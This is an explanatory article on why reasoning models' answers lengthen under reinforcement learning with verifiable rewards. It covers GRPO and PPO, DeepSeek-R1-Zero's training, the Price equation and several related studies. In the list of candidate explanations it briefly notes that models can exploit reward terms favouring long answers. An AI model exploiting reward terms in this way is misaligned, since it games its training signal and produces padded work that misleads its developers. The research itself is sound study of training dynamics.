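# Why Answers Get Longer When Language Models Are Trained by Reinforcement Learning to Reason

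## How reasoning models are trained and what the length curves show

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before giving a final answer. Developers usually make one by taking a model that can already predict text and training it further by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) on mathematics, logic or programming problems whose answers a program can check. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model's answers often get longer during RLVR. A model that starts out using a few hundred tokens (the words or word fragments that language models read and write) per problem may use several thousand by the end, although in many runs the score does not take length into account. Researchers have offered several explanations for this growth, and they disagree about how much of it helps.

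The discussion began with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained it by RLVR directly from a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text, without first giving it worked solutions to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later account of the same work published in *Nature*, includes the training settings, so the run can also illustrate what one step of RLVR involves.

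### One training step

Each step used 32 questions. The model answered each question 16 times, for a total of 512 responses, and the 16 responses to one question form a group. They differ because the software draws each token at random, according to the probabilities the model gives every token in its vocabulary at that position. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses, called the "policy", which reinforcement learning adjusts.

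*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a response can stop. The model can produce the end token, a special token that closes the response, or the response can reach the token cap, the maximum length the developers allow. The end token has a probability at every position, like any other token, so training can make stopping more or less likely even if no one asked for longer or shorter answers. The cap was 32,768 tokens for most of R1-Zero's training run. A response that hits the cap usually hasn't reached its final answer, in which case it scores as wrong.

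Next a program, the verifier, marks each response. For a mathematics problem it extracts the final answer from an agreed place, such as a box, and compares it with the reference answer. For a programming problem a compiler runs the code against test cases. Verifiers make mistakes. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, give the example of a checker that compares strings and so rejects $\frac{1}{e^2}-\frac{1}{6}$ when the reference answer is $\frac{6-e^2}{6e^2}$, which is the same number. R1-Zero's reward had two equally weighted components, one for accuracy and one for format, which required the model to put its reasoning between designated tags. Neither component measures length or the quality of the reasoning.

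Training then converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each response did than expected. DeepSeek's method takes the group's average reward as the expectation and divides each difference from it by the group's standard deviation. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 responses to a question are right (reward 1) and 12 are wrong (reward 0), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to that training step.

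Finally, the training software updates the model's parameters so that tokens in responses with a positive advantage become more probable in their contexts, and tokens in responses with a negative advantage become less probable. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so a decisive idea and a pointless detour in the same correct response get equal credit. DeepSeek repeated this process for 10,400 steps.

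### The GRPO objective

The method with the group average is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), introduced. Training pushes the following quantity up:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1+J_2+\dots+J_G}{G}\right]$$

$$J_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big[\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{KL}[\pi_\theta\|\pi_{ref}]\Big\}$$

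$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid c_{i,t})}{\pi_{\theta_{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid c_{i,t})},\qquad \hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over questions $q$ from the training set and over groups of $G$ responses $o_1,\dots,o_G$ to each question. Response $o_i$ has reward $r_i$ and advantage $\hat{A}_i$, and $J_i$ is its contribution to the total. The sum in $J_i$ runs over the response's $|o_i|$ tokens, where $o_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$, $o_{i,<t}$ is everything in the response before it, and $c_{i,t}$ is the question followed by $o_{i,<t}$. The current policy is $\pi_\theta$, the policy that generated the responses is $\pi_{\theta_{old}}$, and $\pi_{ref}$ is an older copy that training keeps $\pi_\theta$ close to.

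The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. It starts at 1 and drifts because the software uses each batch of responses for several updates. In R1-Zero's run, each batch had 8,192 responses and was used over 16 updates, so by the last one the policy had already been updated 15 times since it generated the text.

Clipping limits this drift, and $\varepsilon$ sets how much is allowed. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.2$ and a token had probability 0.10 when it was sampled. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops rewarding further increases once the probability passes 0.12; if negative, it stops rewarding decreases below 0.08. Because of the $\min$, clipping doesn't apply to a probability that has moved in the wrong direction, so it still gets its full correction. Developers choose very different values of $\varepsilon$. Guo and colleagues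 set it to 10 for the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, which, unlike R1-Zero, started from worked examples. That lets a probability grow elevenfold before clipping applies, and the lower limit of 1 − 10 has no effect because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative.

The final term penalizes the model for moving away from the anchor. $\mathbb{D}_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. GRPO estimates it for each token as $\frac{\pi_{ref}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{ref}}{\pi_\theta}-1$, which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The weight $\beta$ was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. For R1-Zero it was only 0.001, and DeepSeek also reset the anchor to the latest policy every 400 steps, which left the model freer to move away from its starting point. Liu and colleagues drop the term altogether,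 arguing that a rule-based verifier stays accurate however far the model drifts.

The remaining factor, $1/|o_i|$, averages the terms of a response over that response's own length before the outer sum averages over responses (sequence-mean averaging). Liu and colleagues argue that this favours long wrong answers. It is unclear whether their criticism applies to R1-Zero. The objective that Guo and colleagues print for it has no such factor, because it compares the probabilities of whole responses, whereas *DeepSeekMath* compares those of single tokens. But DeepSeek did not release the training code, as Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Logic-RL*, so we cannot tell from the printed formula how the software averaged.

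GRPO took the ratio and the clipping from an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which many groups still use. The two differ mainly in how they compute the advantage. PPO usually trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from the question and the tokens so far. Its prediction at position $t$ is written $V(s_t)$. The advantage is usually computed with Generalized Advantage Estimation, which adds up the later changes in this prediction, with one setting ($\gamma$) that discounts distant rewards and another ($\lambda$) that discounts distant changes. With both set to 1, the sum reduces to the final reward minus $V(s_t)$. A token in a correct response then gets an advantage of 0.7 if the value model had put the chance of success at 0.3 at that point, and 0.1 if it had put it at 0.9. Tokens in the same response can therefore have different advantages,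 unlike in GRPO, but PPO needs a second network about as large as the first. PPO also normally subtracts the divergence penalty from the reward at each token, which adds up over a response and may hold its length down, according to the supplementary information for *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

### What happened to DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek tracked accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0% in the first version of the preprint, and to 77.9% in the *Nature* version. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the model made many attempts at each problem and the most common answer was chosen. During the same training, the average response grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The accuracy curve was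 measured on AIME problems, while the length curve was measured on the training questions.

Guo and colleagues interpret the length curve as steady growth in thinking time, "driven only by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". They say the extra length helped the model develop habits such as re-examining its steps and trying alternative solutions, which raised its scores. They also describe an "aha moment" in training, when the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in the model's reflections.

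Guo and colleagues' description of the growth in length as "intrinsic" fits the first 8,200 steps better than the rest of the run. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the token cap to 65,536, and they report that both accuracy and response length jumped substantially as a result. Roughly the last fifth of the run therefore followed an important external change. They mention no earlier change to the cap, and the reward did not include length. Even in those earlier steps, though, "intrinsic" rules out only direct adjustment by the researchers. The growth could still have come from the reward for correct answers, from the way the loss treats long responses, or from something in the base model.

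Other groups soon saw reward and length rise together too. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using PPO, a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and no divergence penalty. Reward and length rose at every size, though length fluctuated in the largest model. Around step 680 of one run, reward, average length and the length of correct responses containing words like "wait" or "recheck" all began rising faster at the same time. PPO does not use GRPO's group average, so the joint rise does not depend on it.

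Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, applied GRPO to ten base models from several families with the same hyperparameters. Accuracy rose in all ten models, and responses got longer in nine. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from around 300 tokens to over 1,200 within 80 iterations, and its average benchmark score rose from 11.3% to 29.2%. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose score rose from 37.2% to 59.5% without a notable increase in length.

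Not every replication cleanly tests whether length grows unprompted. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists replications that use several different algorithms, and some of their rewards include a length component.

### What two rising curves leave open

Response length and accuracy are both plotted against the number of training steps. Anything that training changes steadily will correlate with accuracy, whether or not it helps. In *Logic-RL*, Xie and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles. Over the first 1,000 steps, its responses grew almost linearly from 500 tokens to 2,000 as accuracy improved. Chinese words also appeared more and more often in its English responses during this training, even though responses that mixed languages tended to score lower.

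A single change to the training setup can also raise both response length and accuracy. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) raised the token cap for a 7-billion-parameter model from 8,000 to 16,000 partway through training. Within 500 steps, the average response grew from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%. The model may have used the extra space to reason better, or the higher cap may have let some responses that were already on the right track finish instead of being cut off. Both explanations would produce much the same curves.

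Average length also doesn't show which responses are getting longer. In a run from *Residual Advantage* (2026), correct responses stayed below about 4,000 tokens while incorrect ones grew to between 9,000 and 12,000. Part of that gap is by design, because the reward penalized length only in correct responses. If half the responses were correct at 4,000 tokens and half were incorrect at 10,000, the average would be 7,000, and most of the tokens would be in incorrect responses. The extra text may not be reasoning, either. Zeng and colleagues examined Mistral-7B's responses as they lengthened and found gibberish in mixed languages, much of it reaching the length cap.

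Answers get longer as accuracy improves during training, but among a given model's answers, the shorter ones tend to be more accurate. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a strong correlation between brevity and accuracy across the models and benchmarks it covers. As with the training trend, this correlation doesn't show that length affects accuracy, because hard problems tend to produce answers that are both long and wrong.

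Finding out what pushes length up requires comparing training runs that differ in only one factor, such as the loss formula, the reward, the length cap or the starting model. These factors clearly matter, since Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that length follows quite different patterns under different RLVR algorithms.

Testing whether the added length improves accuracy requires a separate experiment that varies how long a fully trained model reasons about the same problems.

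A third question is whether the gain in accuracy required longer answers at all. This can be tested by training again with the same data and reward, holding length down, and measuring how much of the improvement remains. Some runs improved without getting longer, which already gives some reason to doubt that the length was needed. In *Reinforcement Learning with Visually Attributable On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), for instance, the average reward rose from 0.4–0.5 to 0.65–0.75 while length ended about where it had begun.

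Why responses get longer, whether the extra tokens help, and whether they are necessary are separate questions. For example, a quirk of the loss might lengthen the responses, but the extra tokens might still be useful to the trained model, and a different training procedure might have reached the same accuracy with half of them.

The candidate explanations for the push itself are these, and several could operate in the same run:

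- Longer reasoning finds more correct answers, so a reward for correct answers favours it.
- The loss averages over tokens in a way that weakens the penalty on long wrong answers.
- On hard problems, where most attempts fail, the algorithm spreads the blame for failure over the tokens in a way that leaves longer responses better off.
- Developers move length themselves, through token caps and through reward terms that favour long answers, which models can exploit, as the experiments in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) showed.
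- Training releases a habit of long, reflective answers that the starting model already had, and early updates amplify it because the model changes most easily in that direction, the account in *Steepest Paths First* (2026).

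## How a reward for correctness can change length

Training with a verifier that checks only the final answer can still change the length of responses. Each update makes some responses more likely and others less likely. Average length goes up if the responses that become more likely are longer on average than those that become less likely, and goes down if they are shorter.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses the term "trait hitchhiking" for when a trait that the reward doesn't target spreads or fades in a language model because of the responses it happens to come with. The paper compares this to the work of the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who selected silver foxes only for tameness and within a few generations had foxes that also had floppy ears and curled tails. Response length in RLVR may be one such trait.

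### The Price equation

Soubki and colleagues show that an equation from evolutionary biology describes such changes exactly. Let $P_t(q,o)$ be the probability of drawing question $q$ from a fixed set and then getting response $o$ from the policy after $t$ updates. Let $s_t(q,o)$ be a score for some trait of that response, and $T_t$ the trait's average over all questions and responses. The effect of the next update on each response is a ratio:

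$$\omega_t(q,o)=\frac{P_{t+1}(q,o)}{P_t(q,o)}$$

A response with $\omega=1.2$ has become 20% more likely. The average of $\omega$ under the old policy is always 1, because the new probabilities add up to 1. An average under the new policy also equals an average under the old policy with every term multiplied by $\omega$. The change in the trait's average is therefore

$$\begin{aligned}\Delta T_t&=\mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t s_{t+1}]-\mathbb{E}_t[s_t]\\&=\mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t s_t]-\mathbb{E}_t[s_t]+\mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t(s_{t+1}-s_t)]\\&=\mathrm{Cov}_t(\omega_t,s_t)+\mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t(s_{t+1}-s_t)]\end{aligned}$$

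where $\mathbb{E}_t$ and $\mathrm{Cov}_t$ are the average and covariance under the old policy. The last line uses the definition of covariance, $\mathbb{E}[\omega s]-\mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s]$, with $\mathbb{E}[\omega]=1$.

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. The first term is selection, the effect of some responses becoming more common than others. The second is transmission, the effect of the same response getting a different trait score after the update. Transmission can matter for traits inside the network, since an update may change how the model represents a given text. It is zero for length. A text of 400 tokens has 400 tokens no matter which version of the model generated it, so with $L$ for length,

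$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[L]=\mathrm{Cov}_t(\omega_t,L)$$

This holds for updates of any size and for any training algorithm, as long as the set of questions stays the same. The covariance is also the same whether long responses gain probability because careful checking made them correct or because of some accident in the loss formula.

The reward affects length only through $\omega$, so the change in length depends on how reward varies with length among the model's responses and how the training procedure turns rewards into changes in probability.

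### One group worked by hand

For example, a group of four responses to one problem might have two correct ones, with 100 and 400 tokens, and two wrong ones, with 200 and 1,000. If correct responses earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average length is 425 and the average reward is 0.5. The average of length times reward is (100 + 400 + 0 + 0)/4 = 125, so the covariance of length and reward is 125 − 425 × 0.5 = −87.5, which means longer responses tended to earn less.

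Now suppose that these are the only responses the model can give, each with probability 0.25, and that an update makes the correct ones 20% more likely and the wrong ones 20% less likely. The probabilities become 0.30 and 0.20, and the new average length is

$$0.30\times(100+400)+0.20\times(200+1000)=390$$

which is 35 tokens shorter. The Price equation gives the same answer. Here $\omega$ equals $1+0.4(r-0.5)$, where $r$ is the reward, so its covariance with length is 0.4 × (−87.5) = −35.

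With a reward of 0 or 1 there is a shortcut. If a fraction $p$ of the responses is correct,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(L,r)=p(1-p)\,(\bar L_{\text{correct}}-\bar L_{\text{wrong}})$$

In the example this is 0.25 × (250 − 600), again −87.5. The sign depends only on whether the correct responses are longer or shorter on average than the wrong ones. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when half the responses are correct. It is zero when all of them are correct or all are wrong, and in those cases GRPO gets no signal from the group.

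Repeating the update many times would eliminate the wrong responses and leave the 100-token and 400-token ones with equal shares, for an average of 250 tokens. If training only reweights whole responses according to whether they are right or wrong, the average length on a problem moves towards the average length of the correct responses the model already gave, and stops there. Such reweighting could explain a run like DeepSeek-Math-7B's, in which length roughly quadrupled, only if the correct responses to a typical problem were already about four times as long as the average response before training began.

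### How closely the equation tracks real training

The Price equation follows from the definitions, so no experiment could refute it. Soubki and colleagues instead ran three experiments to test whether the covariance, estimated from a limited sample of responses, matches the actual change.

The first experiment used a toy policy, a table of probabilities for 16 possible actions on each of 512 prompts. Each action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of a reward. Some actions also had a trait, which Soubki and colleagues made either more or less common among high-quality actions. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait spread when it was more common among high-quality actions and became rarer when it was less common among them, even though it never affected the reward. It could not spread if no action had it to begin with. With so few actions, they could compute the covariance exactly,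 and the sum of the covariances overlapped the measured curve.

In the second experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. They then measured how much the model changed its answers to match wrong suggestions. To estimate $\omega$, they took responses from before each update and computed the ratio of their probabilities under the old and new policies. The final estimates, averaged over three runs per condition, came within 0.016 of the measured change.

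When the suggestions in training were correct 75% or 90% of the time, two of the three runs ended with the model following almost every wrong suggestion. At 50% one run did, and at 10% and 25% none did. Because runs with equally accurate suggestions ended differently, a correlation measured at the start isn't enough to predict the result. Copying a suggestion that is right 75% of the time increases reward for a model that can't yet do the arithmetic but reduces it once the model can, so the result probably depends on whether the model learns to copy or to do the arithmetic first. The relation between length and reward could reverse during training in the same way.

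The third experiment tracked 15 features of a 2-billion-parameter model's internal activity during 20 updates on grade-school word problems. Soubki and colleagues trained only the layers above the one where they measured the features, which kept the transmission term at zero. The estimated and measured changes correlated at 0.98. Features associated with higher reward at the start generally became stronger, and those associated with lower reward generally became weaker. Most of this change had happened by steps 3 to 5, but accuracy continued to improve afterward.

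None of these experiments tracked length. The covariance would also be harder to estimate for long reasoning, because the ratio $\omega$ for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If an update makes every token 0.1% more likely, a 50-token response becomes about 5% more likely, but a 5,000-token response becomes about 148 times more likely. A few responses like that would dominate the estimate.

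Soubki and colleagues offer the equation as a way to account for changes between two versions of a model, not to forecast them. It also gives a single total, without separating the causes. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and coauthors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses those causes. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it across several reinforcement learning pipelines. Apollo Research mainly wants to find out which pressures spread misaligned traits. Applied to length, the same approach would mean separating the increase caused by the reward from the increase caused by, say, the way the loss averages over tokens.

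### From the gradient to the expected length

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *IAPO*. It starts from the direction of the parameter update, so it applies before anyone has sampled from the new policy. Their method, Information-Aware Policy Optimization, adds a bonus to the GRPO advantage of tokens that reduce the model's uncertainty about its final answer. They wanted to know whether this bonus would produce shorter responses than GRPO alone.

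Suppose GRPO's update leads to parameters $\theta_{\text{GRPO}}$, and the bonus moves them a little further, to $\theta_{\text{GRPO}}+\eta\,\Delta\theta$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The extra step changes the log probability of the token at position $t$ by about $\eta g_t$, where $g_t$ is the slope of that log probability in the direction $\Delta\theta$. Adding up the slopes over a whole response gives

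$$S(o)=\sum_t g_t$$

and the probability of the response is multiplied by about $1+\eta S(o)$. This factor plays the part of $\omega$, and averaging length over the new probabilities gives the theorem:

$$\frac{L_{\text{IAPO}}-L_{\text{GRPO}}}{\eta}\approx\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(o),S(o)\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{IAPO}}$ and $L_{\text{GRPO}}$ are the expected lengths after the two updates, and the covariance is over responses from the GRPO-trained policy.

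The proof doesn't rely on what the bonus rewards, so $\Delta\theta$ could be any small change to the parameters, including an ordinary GRPO update. The theorem is useful for studying length because $S(o)$ includes side effects that the four-response example left out. In that example each response's probability depended on its own reward, but in a neural network all responses share the same parameters. An update that favours one long correct response therefore also favours other responses that use similar phrases, some of them wrong and some of them never sampled.

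He and colleagues also argue that their method must shorten responses, because longer ones contain more uninformative tokens and so have a lower total score. This argument fails as presented because they standardize the token scores within each response, subtracting that response's mean, so the scores add up to zero regardless of length. The theorem still holds, but whether the covariance is negative has to be measured.

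Their experiments do include some large reductions in length. Training shortened Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to grade-school problems from 157 tokens to 84, while the share of problems it solved within 16 attempts fell only from 97.9% to 97.4%. The results are less consistent elsewhere. On competition mathematics, their smallest model averaged 164 tokens with IAPO and 162 with DAPO, another variant of GRPO. The main comparison also doesn't include plain GRPO, the method the theorem is about.

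### Wrong answers are usually longer

The four-response example had a negative covariance because its wrong responses were longer on average, as wrong responses usually are. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* gives the average lengths of correct and wrong responses for four models on three benchmarks: MATH500 (500 competition problems), AIME 2024, and MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics questions). The R1-Distill models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

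| Average tokens, correct / wrong | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 / 11,519 | 7,462 / 14,269 | 1,577 / 3,431 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 / 10,436 | 6,953 / 14,576 | 818 / 1,377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 / 815 | 779 / 989 | 382 / 460 |
| Phi-4 | 529 / 1,107 | 932 / 1,333 | 383 / 406 |

Wrong responses are longer on average in all twelve comparisons. The difference is smallest for Phi-4 on MMLU-STEM, at 6%, and largest for the two R1-Distill models on MATH500, where wrong responses are more than three times as long as correct ones. Some of these averages come from small samples. Only 142 of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's 2,000 MATH500 responses were wrong, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct gave just 51 correct responses on AIME. But sampling error is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern.

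Wrong responses may be longer because some reach what the paper calls a "deadend", a point from which the correct answer has become unlikely. Deadends in language models are often endless repetition or a long detour, so responses that get stuck there are both long and wrong. A token cap can also make the longest responses wrong by cutting them off before they give an answer.

All four models had already had some further training, so the table doesn't directly describe a base model at the start of RLVR. A bigger limitation is that the table combines responses to many different problems.

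### Harder problems and longer answers

Because hard problems tend to draw long, wrong answers, wrong answers can be longer on average even if longer answers do better on every single problem. Suppose a model answers an easy problem and a hard one ten times each:

| Problem | Correct responses | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9, averaging 300 tokens | 1, of 200 tokens |
| Hard | 1, of 1,200 tokens | 9, averaging 1,000 tokens |
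| Both together | 10, averaging 390 tokens | 10, averaging 920 tokens |

On both the easy problem and the hard one, the correct responses are longer on average than the wrong ones. When the two problems are combined, the wrong responses are on average more than twice as long as the correct ones. The covariance of length and reward is +9 on the easy problem, +18 on the hard one, and −132.5 across all twenty responses.

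The effect of training depends on the figures for each problem separately. GRPO compares each response with others to the same problem, so it would favour longer answers on both problems here. The Price equation shows that the separate figures are what matter for any algorithm. The probabilities of all the responses to one problem add up to 1 before and after the update, so $\omega$ averages 1 on each problem, and an update can't move probability from the answers to a hard problem to the answers to an easy one. With a fixed set of problems, any change in average length therefore comes only from covariance between $\omega$ and length within problems.

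We therefore can't tell from pooled lengths whether selecting answers by reward would make them longer or shorter. The two patterns often occur together. In *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), which tests several methods for shortening the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones on all three datasets, and answers on MATH-500 also got longer as the problems got harder.

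*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) measures how accuracy varies with response length in models before any further training. It expresses each response's length as the number of standard deviations above or below the mean for correct responses to the same question. On questions the model sometimes solved, accuracy was highest near that mean or slightly below it, and fell for responses that were much shorter or much longer. On easy questions, accuracy stayed high at almost every length, with a small drop for the longest responses. On the hardest questions, it was low at every length.

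Within a problem, accuracy seems to rise with length up to a point and then fall, so the sign of the covariance between length and reward depends on where a model's responses lie in that range. Selection by reward shortens answers if most of the failures ran on too long, and lengthens them if the model mostly fails by answering too soon.

Part of the hump may come from the method, though. Measuring length against the correct responses automatically puts those responses near the centre, especially when there are few of them. If a question has only two correct responses, they are always the same distance either side of zero, while the wrong ones can be anywhere. Averaging many such questions would produce a peak in the middle even if length had nothing to do with accuracy. This effect is weaker for questions with many correct responses, and it doesn't obviously explain why the peak is sometimes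 a little below the centre.

The mix of problems can also distort the length curves that developers plot during training. In the example above, responses average 290 tokens on the easy problem and 1,020 on the hard one. If half the problems in each batch are hard, the overall average is 655 tokens. If the developers then raise the share of hard problems to three quarters, the average rises to about 838, although the model hasn't changed. A schedule that drops problems once the model reliably solves them could have the same effect. Soubki and colleagues avoid this by measuring traits on a fixed set of prompts kept separate from the training batches, and the same precaution would make length curves easier to interpret.

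### Why length can grow anyway

Comparisons of responses to the same problem provide less evidence than data pooled across problems, but they suggest that, on problems a model sometimes solves, unusually long responses are less often correct. If so, selection by reward alone should keep length from growing or reduce it, but in many runs length grows severalfold.

The Price equation allows this because the change in average length depends on the covariance of length with $\omega$, and $\omega$ can differ between responses with the same reward. In the earlier example, each of the four responses has probability 0.25. Suppose an update raises the probability of the 400-token correct response to 0.35, lowers that of the 200-token wrong one to 0.15, and leaves the other two unchanged. Accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. Average length also rises, from 425 tokens to 445, although the covariance of length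 and reward in the group was −87.5. Length rises because the update moves probability from a short wrong response to a longer correct one, without making the 1,000-token wrong response less likely.

An explanation for growing answers must show either why real updates would be lopsided in this way or that longer answers earn more reward on the problems that drive the training. The updates could be lopsided because the loss penalizes long wrong answers lightly, or because training can easily strengthen a habit even when its link to reward is weak.

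## Longer reasoning as a means to correct answers on hard problems

The simplest explanation for growing answers is that longer answers get more problems right. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Some problems need more steps, or more attempts, than the model spends on them at the start of training.
2. Checking an attempt is easier for the model than producing a right one.
3. Longer responses therefore succeed more often on those problems.
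4. A reward for correct answers makes the longer responses more common.

If all of this holds, training with a verifier that ignores length will still lengthen responses to hard problems, and the growth should end once extra tokens stop making correct answers more likely.

Models seem to work differently on hard problems. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that models spend more of their reasoning proposing hypotheses as mathematics problems get harder and the reasoning gets longer. This is only a correlation, and a model might try many ideas on a problem that a shorter method would have solved.

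### When more attempts help

Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, tie the value of extra attempts to how easily the model can check them. In their simplest case, each attempt fails independently with probability $p$, and the model recognizes a right answer when it finds one. A response with room for $k$ attempts then fails only if every attempt does, which has probability $p^k$. If $p=0.9$, the success rate is 10% with one attempt, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty. A model that couldn't tell right attempts from wrong ones, and picked one of its twenty at random, would still be right 10% of the time and could improve only by lowering $p$.

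Setlur and colleagues use "asymmetry" to mean a difference in how well a model performs two skills, and they say a response "chains" asymmetries when it alternates between those skills. The asymmetry they study most is the verification-generation gap, where a model checks answers better than it produces them.

In one study, researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on two tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine a set of numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Checking an equation takes one calculation, but finding one can take many tries. Raising the cap on response length from 512 to 2,048 tokens increased both accuracy and response length. The other task was multiplying two five-digit numbers, where checking a result can take as much work as computing it. On this task, accuracy levelled off once the cap reached 2,048 tokens, and response length fluctuated well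 below the cap.

Setlur and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on multiplications worked out by stronger models, which included checks of intermediate steps, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time responses got longer, and the trained model kept improving when allowed more tokens than in training. Without the fine-tuning, giving the model 16 times as many tokens had raised accuracy by no more than 2%.

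This fits the argument, but the ability to check is not the only difference in the comparison. The model may also have learned better multiplication from the stronger models' solutions, or simply a habit of writing at length. The Countdown model had also received some earlier fine-tuning.

### How rare long solutions take over

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) prove that reinforcement learning lengthens answers in one simple setting. The model receives $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1, and must give their product, known as the parity. The training data contain short solutions, which give the product immediately, and long solutions, which list the running products and end with the answer. For example, the long solution for 1, −1, −1, 1, −1 is 1, −1, 1, 1, −1. A fraction $p$ of the solutions are long.

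The long form is easy to learn because each step multiplies the previous result by one more number, but the short form is very hard to learn from examples. All but one of the numbers together give no information about the product, so learning part of the rule doesn't improve the model's guesses. Researchers believe the number of examples standard networks need to learn the short form grows exponentially with $d$.

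Training on next-token prediction therefore produces a model with two habits. With probability $p$ it writes a long solution, which is right. With probability $1-p$ it gives a short one, which is a coin flip. Its accuracy is

$$p+\frac{1-p}{2}=\frac{1+p}{2}$$

The reinforcement learning is easiest to follow with an algorithm called STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which samples answers, discards the wrong ones and trains the model to imitate the rest. All the long answers survive, but only half of the short ones do. The share of long answers among the survivors, and so in the model's next round of answers, is

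$$p'=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

which doubles the odds of a long answer, since $\frac{p'}{1-p'}=2\,\frac{p}{1-p}$. If a quarter of the solutions are long at first and $d=50$, so that a long answer has 50 tokens and a short one has 1 (leaving out the end token), the formulas give:

| Round | Share of long answers | Average length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 13.3 | 62.5% |
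| 1 | 40% | 20.6 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 57% | 29.0 | 78.6% |
| 3 | 73% | 36.6 | 86.4% |
| 4 | 84% | 42.3 | 92.1% |
| 5 | 91% | 45.8 | 95.7% |

The covariance of length and reward is positive throughout because every wrong answer is short. In the starting model, correct answers average 20.6 tokens and wrong answers average 1.

Answers keep getting longer after the first round because the model can't learn what made the correct short answers right. On new strings of numbers, its short answers are again right only half the time, so half of them are filtered out in every round. If training only reweighted a fixed set of responses, the correct short answers would keep their 60% share of the selected answers, and growth would stop after the first round. Instead, growth ends only when no short answers remain. Every answer is then correct, so there is nothing left to select, and every answer has the longest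 form in the training data. This process won't produce a 100-token solution if the data contains none.

The change looks more sudden under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most probable token. A long answer always begins with $x_1$, the first number in the list, and a short guess equals $x_1$ half the time, so $x_1$ is the most probable first token, with probability $(1+p)/2$. After $x_1$, the answer continues with probability $2p/(1+p)$ and ends with probability $(1-p)/(1+p)$, so ending is more probable when $p<1/3$. Below that threshold the model outputs only $x_1$ and is right half the time, while above it the model writes out the whole calculation and is always right. A model that starts at $p$ = 25% crosses the threshold after one round, and a model that starts at 1% crosses it after six.

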